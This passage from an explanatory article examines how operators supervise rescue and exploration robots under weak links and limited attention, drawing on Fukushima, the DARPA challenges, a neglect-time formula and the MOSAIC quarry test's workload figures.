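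Past losses show that no single rule covers every danger. In 2003, Japan lost the deep-diving robot Kaiko when the cable between it and its launcher broke during a typhoon. The British vehicle Autosub2 disappeared in 2005 under an Antarctic ice shelf, where a vehicle that floats upwards gets stuck beneath the ice. In 2014, the American hybrid vehicle Nereus was lost at about 9,900 metres, probably because part of it imploded. A better response to a lost link might have helped in the first two cases but could not have saved Nereus.

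A vehicle that surfaces far from its ship may drift away, so it needs a beacon with its own battery to help its owner find it. Salvage law generally lets owners keep lost property unless they have abandoned it, so Plattform Lernende Systeme is probably oversimplifying when it writes that under international maritime law, an unmanned system in international waters belongs to whoever finds it.

In the wind-farm scenario, the robot's drive fails, it sends a call for help, and two other vehicles carry it back to base. This plan depends on the call getting through, and a robot that has lost all power cannot send one. It is safer to have the robot report at agreed times and to treat a missed report as a call for help. The searchers then at least know its route and when it was last in contact. The docking researchers kept 80 metres of spare cable in case they had to retrieve their 2026 prototype,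 a fallback that needs no message from the vehicle.

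## Disaster missions and robot teams: control under scarce attention

A rescue robot is usually close enough to its operator for commands to arrive almost at once, as long as the link works. But the operator's attention is scarce, because the same person may have to steer, look for survivors, report to the commander and monitor several other robots, possibly after a night without sleep.

### Tired operators and distrusted software

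After the attacks of 11 September 2001, robots searched beneath the rubble of the World Trade Center, in gaps that neither people nor dogs could enter. Chiou and colleagues describe operators who were exhausted and short of sleep, could see little in the dust and poor light, and made mistakes.

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the robot operators were plant workers with only brief training. They often drove the robots for many hours in protective suits while their radiation alarms went off. Some of the robots had autonomous functions that could have relieved the operators, but nobody used them because the people in charge did not trust them. They were cautious because a robot that gets stuck in a radioactive corridor may stay there and block it, but their caution left all the work to operators in a poor state to do it.

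Disaster robots still had hardly any autonomy around 2020. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to distrust, irregular surroundings, and the need for human judgement, for instance in deciding whether a victim is alive.

Operators still do the most delicate work at Fukushima by remote control. In November 2024 and again in April 2025, the plant's owner, TEPCO, took a sample of melted fuel weighing less than a gram from reactor 2. Workers pushed a telescopic device in through a pipe, and operators in a control room guided its gripper using cameras. Direct control makes sense here because the operators can take their time, and a device stuck in the opening would be a serious loss. Human error is still possible, however. TEPCO called off its first attempt, in August 2024, because workers had put the pipes in the wrong order.

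### One robot and a room full of operators

Fukushima prompted DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, to hold the DARPA Robotics Challenge. In the June 2015 final, 23 teams each had an hour to complete eight tasks, which included driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Each team had one robot, and several people could control it together.

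DARPA deliberately made the link worse. In the December 2013 trials, it switched every minute between a good connection and one with a tenth of the capacity and ten times the delay. Inside the mock building at the final, only a channel of 9,600 bits per second stayed open continuously. The compressed video frame from the undersea example would take about eight seconds to send at that rate. A much faster link for pictures worked in one-second bursts, with gaps of up to 30 seconds.

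Many teams responded by dividing the work in a similar way. The operator placed a virtual valve over the real one in the robot's three-dimensional measurements. Software then planned the arm's movement, and the operator checked a preview before letting it start. The operator handled recognition, which robots did badly at the time, and did not need live pictures while the arm was moving.

Even with this help, people caused many of the failures. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson et al., 2016) concluded that operator error was one of the greatest threats to the robots' stability and performance. It recommended interfaces that prevent errors, limit the damage and let the operator undo a command. The evidence comes largely from the teams' own accounts, so it cannot give a reliable error rate. But the operators were trained engineers who had prepared for known tasks,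 and a tired fire crew would be unlikely to do better.

Norton and colleagues (2017) observed 20 of the teams in their control rooms for *Analysis of Human–Robot Interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the operators' abilities with the robot's and combined data from several sensors in views the operators could change. The teams had very different robots, so this correlation doesn't prove that the balance caused the better results.

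### One supervisor for a whole team

DARPA's next competition, the Subterranean Challenge (2018 to 2021), reversed the ratio of people to robots. Teams had to explore unknown tunnels, underground urban structures and caves, and report the type and position of objects such as backpacks, ropes and mannequins. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that only one person, the human supervisor, could communicate with the robots once they entered the course. DARPA wanted to limit human intervention and force the teams to develop more autonomy.

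The rock also broke the radio links, so the robots of Team CSIRO Data61 dropped small relay stations along the way and drove back towards the base when they had data to deliver. They also exchanged maps and data with each other, so one robot could deliver another's findings or finish exploring a side passage that another had left. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy in 16 Real-World Search* that the team's most effective mode was "directed autonomy", in which the robots divided the work by bidding for tasks and the supervisor influenced them by marking a region as more or less important.

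The supervisor also had to check every find. To recognise objects in unfamiliar places, the team's detectors had to be allowed many false alarms. But in the final run, a team could submit only 45 reports for 40 hidden objects, so it had few reports to spare for false alarms. The robots first filtered out repeated sightings, and the supervisor then compared each remaining picture with the map before sending the report.

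Other leading teams also tried to save the supervisor's attention. Team CERBERUS, which beat CSIRO Data61 to first place on a tie-break, had its supervisor work at several computers in the early rounds but combined everything on one for the final. Team MARBLE, which came third, describes its approach as "autonomy-first" in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023).

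According to *NeBula* (2021), Team CoSTAR found that a single supervisor became a bottleneck even near the entrance, where the link still worked. The team built an assistant, Copilot, that takes over some of the supervisor's tasks and suggests what to do next. Copilot's aims include less switching between programs and a single display for all critical information, according to *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022).

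### What the supervisor added

Robinson and colleagues later tested how much the supervisor contributed. Two very experienced operators each completed six half-hour missions on an outdoor course, with three or four ground robots and 16 hidden objects per mission. In half the missions, the operator could direct or steer the robots. In the rest, the robots explored by themselves, and the operator only confirmed what they found.

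With an operator in control, the teams found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 when the robots were on their own. The 81 seems to include two objects confirmed after time ran out, which the table leaves out.

| Course and operator | Operator could direct the robots | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
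| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

Seven of the eleven additional objects come from a single pair of missions, in which an added obstacle left only a narrow gap. The robots failed to get through it on their own, but the operator got them through. In most of the other pairs, the operator made little difference. This concentration of the benefit at one difficult spot supports the 2021 rule better than the totals do. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less.

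The operators steered by hand for only about two minutes per mission, but directing the robots still took attention away from the pictures they sent back. A picture waited 1 minute 43 seconds on average before the operator looked at it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots explored alone. In one mission, a robot took 43 seconds to detect the mannequin representing a survivor, but the operator opened the report more than ten minutes later. Delays like this undo much of the benefit of fast detection, though a real rescue team might do better, since nobody had asked these operators to review pictures quickly.

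The comparison may favor the autonomous missions. The missions with operator control always came first, so the operators had already seen the course and its objects when they confirmed the robots' finds in the second mission. This may also have made their reviews faster. The researchers had placed the radio relays in advance, so the experiment provides little evidence about broken links.

More operator control can also do harm. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. One of their own operators recalled a cave mission in which the team distrusted the software and took control, and the robots rolled over and were damaged.

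### How many robots one person can handle

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple upper limit. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot works usefully without attention. Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator then needs to get it working again. The largest number of robots that one person can keep busy is

N = (NT + IT) / IT.

If each robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one operator can handle at most 10 robots. The operator helps each robot in turn for a minute and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

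This only works if the robots need help in turn. Two may need it at once, and one then has to wait. We can estimate the effect with a standard queueing model, in which both times vary randomly around their averages and the operator helps one robot at a time. The neglect time averages 9 minutes in every row.

| Robots | Average interaction time | Operator busy | Average wait for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
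| 5 | 1 minute | 48% | 0.5 minutes |
| 10 | 1 minute | 83% | 2.0 minutes |
| 5 | 2 minutes | 76% | 2.2 minutes |

With ten robots, each waits two minutes on average for one minute of help, although the operator is free for a sixth of the time. In the last row, the operator needs an extra minute to understand the robot's situation before acting, and robots in a team of five wait slightly longer than those in a team of ten did without the extra minute. The loss of awareness that comes with watching instead of steering therefore lengthens waits in a team, because the operator has to catch up again with every switch between robots.

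Disaster sites make this worse in other ways. Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. If rubble reduces it to 3 minutes and each rescue takes 3 minutes, the limit falls from 10 to 2. Robots in the same building also tend to need help at the same time, for instance when smoke spreads or a radio relay fails, which violates the model's assumption that they need it independently. Operators also have other work, and one who spends 40 percent of the time checking pictures can handle at most six robots under the original assumptions.

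Robinson and colleagues cite a lower range of four to eight semi-autonomous robots per operator. Even that range is too high for triage, where one decision about two injured people may take all of the commander's attention.

Plattform Lernende Systeme uses a chemical plant fire as a scenario. Groups of drones and ground robots explore the site, monitor the rescuers' physical condition and call for specialised robots or people when they need them. The scenario does not specify how many people answer these calls, although by the formula this number matters as much as the robots' skill.

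### MOSAIC: four working robots in a quarry

*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) tests the same arrangement in the field. It aimed to have one person supervise five robots: three scouts and two "scientists" with measuring instruments. The scenario is a search for resources on the Moon, but the robots were in a Swiss quarry with an ordinary wireless network, so signal delay played no part and the results mostly concern the operator's attention.

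The software represents every objective, such as a place to explore or a rock to measure, as a point on a shared map. Each robot works out how much it would gain from each point, given its equipment, the distance and its battery, and compares the result with the other robots' values. Suppose a rock is worth 10 to both scientist robots, but the distance reduces that value by 3 for one and 6 for the other. The nearer robot has a value of 7 and the other has 4, so the nearer one claims the rock. If a robot fails, its points become available to any teammate with the right equipment.

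The operator can step in at three levels:

- At mission level, the operator adds, removes or prioritises points, and the robots decide who does what.
- At task level, the operator sends one robot to a position or starts a stored movement, and the robot carries it out alone.
- At driver level, the operator steers the robot or its arm directly.

A robot goes back to choosing its own objectives once the operator stops steering it. It also asks for help at one fixed point, when it reaches a rock. It sends a picture and waits for a person to choose where to measure. The designers decided in advance that this step needs a person, so the robot needs no competence analysis here. The operator has to notice any other problem, such as a robot that cannot start its program.

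The final test lasted 40 minutes, on a site of about 60 by 40 metres. Only four robots took part, because water had damaged the scout Dodo earlier in the campaign. The summary of *MOSAIC* places this failure "during the mission", but the detailed account shows that it happened before the final run. The test therefore shows that the team could work without a planned member, which is easier than coping with the loss of one halfway through.

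### What the percentages count

*A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators for Multi-Robot Lunar and Planetary* (Richter, Oberacker and colleagues, 2026) defines the measures used in the test. The results included a task completion rate of 82.3 percent, an autonomy ratio of 86 percent and an operator workload of 78.2 percent.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
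| 82.3% of tasks completed | 14 of 17 measurements on rocks and ground | Exploration, and whether the data were any use |
| 86% autonomy ratio | Time robots spent working or planning alone, as a share of that time plus teleoperation and troubleshooting | Monitoring by the operator |
| 78.2% operator workload | Share of mission time the operator spent on the robots | How hard the work was, and the work of the science team |

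The wheeled robot Husky took six of the 14 completed measurements. These counted as complete even though the ground was so wet that the readings had little scientific value. The team as a whole identified 18 of the 32 rocks and coloured sand patches on the site (56 percent), which is a better measure of the search than the number of completed measurements.

The autonomy ratio counts planning as autonomous work, while another measure, downtime, counts it as idleness. A robot that spent the whole mission planning would score 100 percent on both. The team's reported downtime was 52 percent, partly because Husky's software wrongly recorded real work as planning, but without Husky it was still 38 percent.

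### Did autonomy free the operator?

The operator spent 31.4 percent of the 40-minute mission on teleoperation, 27.3 percent on monitoring and 19.5 percent on troubleshooting, which left about nine minutes for everything else.

Four robots kept this operator busy for more than three quarters of the mission, a much heavier workload than the autonomy ratio suggests. If each robot needs attention 14 percent of the time, the formula allows seven robots per person. The ratio underestimates the workload mainly because it ignores monitoring. Divided by four, the whole workload comes to almost 20 percent of the operator's time per robot, which limits one person to about five robots, even if no two ever needed attention at the same moment.

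The operator spent about a third of the mission in unplanned manual control of the four robots. The average per robot was only 8.45 percent, but this understates the burden because the operator can steer only one robot at a time, so the shares add up. They ranged from 0.1 percent for Dilly to 17 percent for Spot, both scouts.

Much of this work came from faults. A software and network problem initially kept Spot from running its autonomous program, so the operator drove it by hand and used it as a mobile camera. Dodo had been the only robot that could detect rocks automatically, and without it the operator had to watch the cameras and mark the points manually. If Spot had needed no steering and no robot had needed troubleshooting, the workload would have been about 42 percent, which is probably what the system can achieve when nothing fails. A disaster team should plan with the higher figure,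 because robots in rubble will break down, and each breakdown reduces autonomy while adding work for the operator.

Autonomy helped, because without it one person could have moved only one of the four robots at a time. But Oberacker and colleagues ran no comparison with fewer robots or less autonomy, and they report a single final mission, so we can't tell how much attention the software saved. The workload figure is also uncertain, because Richter and colleagues estimated it from video recordings, a method they call "feasible but noisy". They recommend that the software log the operator's commands instead, but a log would miss the time an operator spends watching a screen without giving commands.

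The operator also had help from geologists at a second station, who examined the data and chose where to measure. The operator then adjusted the position of the robot's arm. This sensible division of work resembles the one between a robot operator and a mission commander, but a fire service would have to count both people in its staffing.

Oberacker and colleagues consider 78 percent too high for longer missions, because the operator has to stay attentive for failures and difficult measurements. They suggest software that sorts the operator's open tasks by urgency, and a second person who only teleoperates. They next aim to run about ten robots with two or three operators, which is three to five robots per person and close to the ratio they had in the quarry. For a rescue team with a similar workload, a second operator would probably be more useful than a fifth robot.
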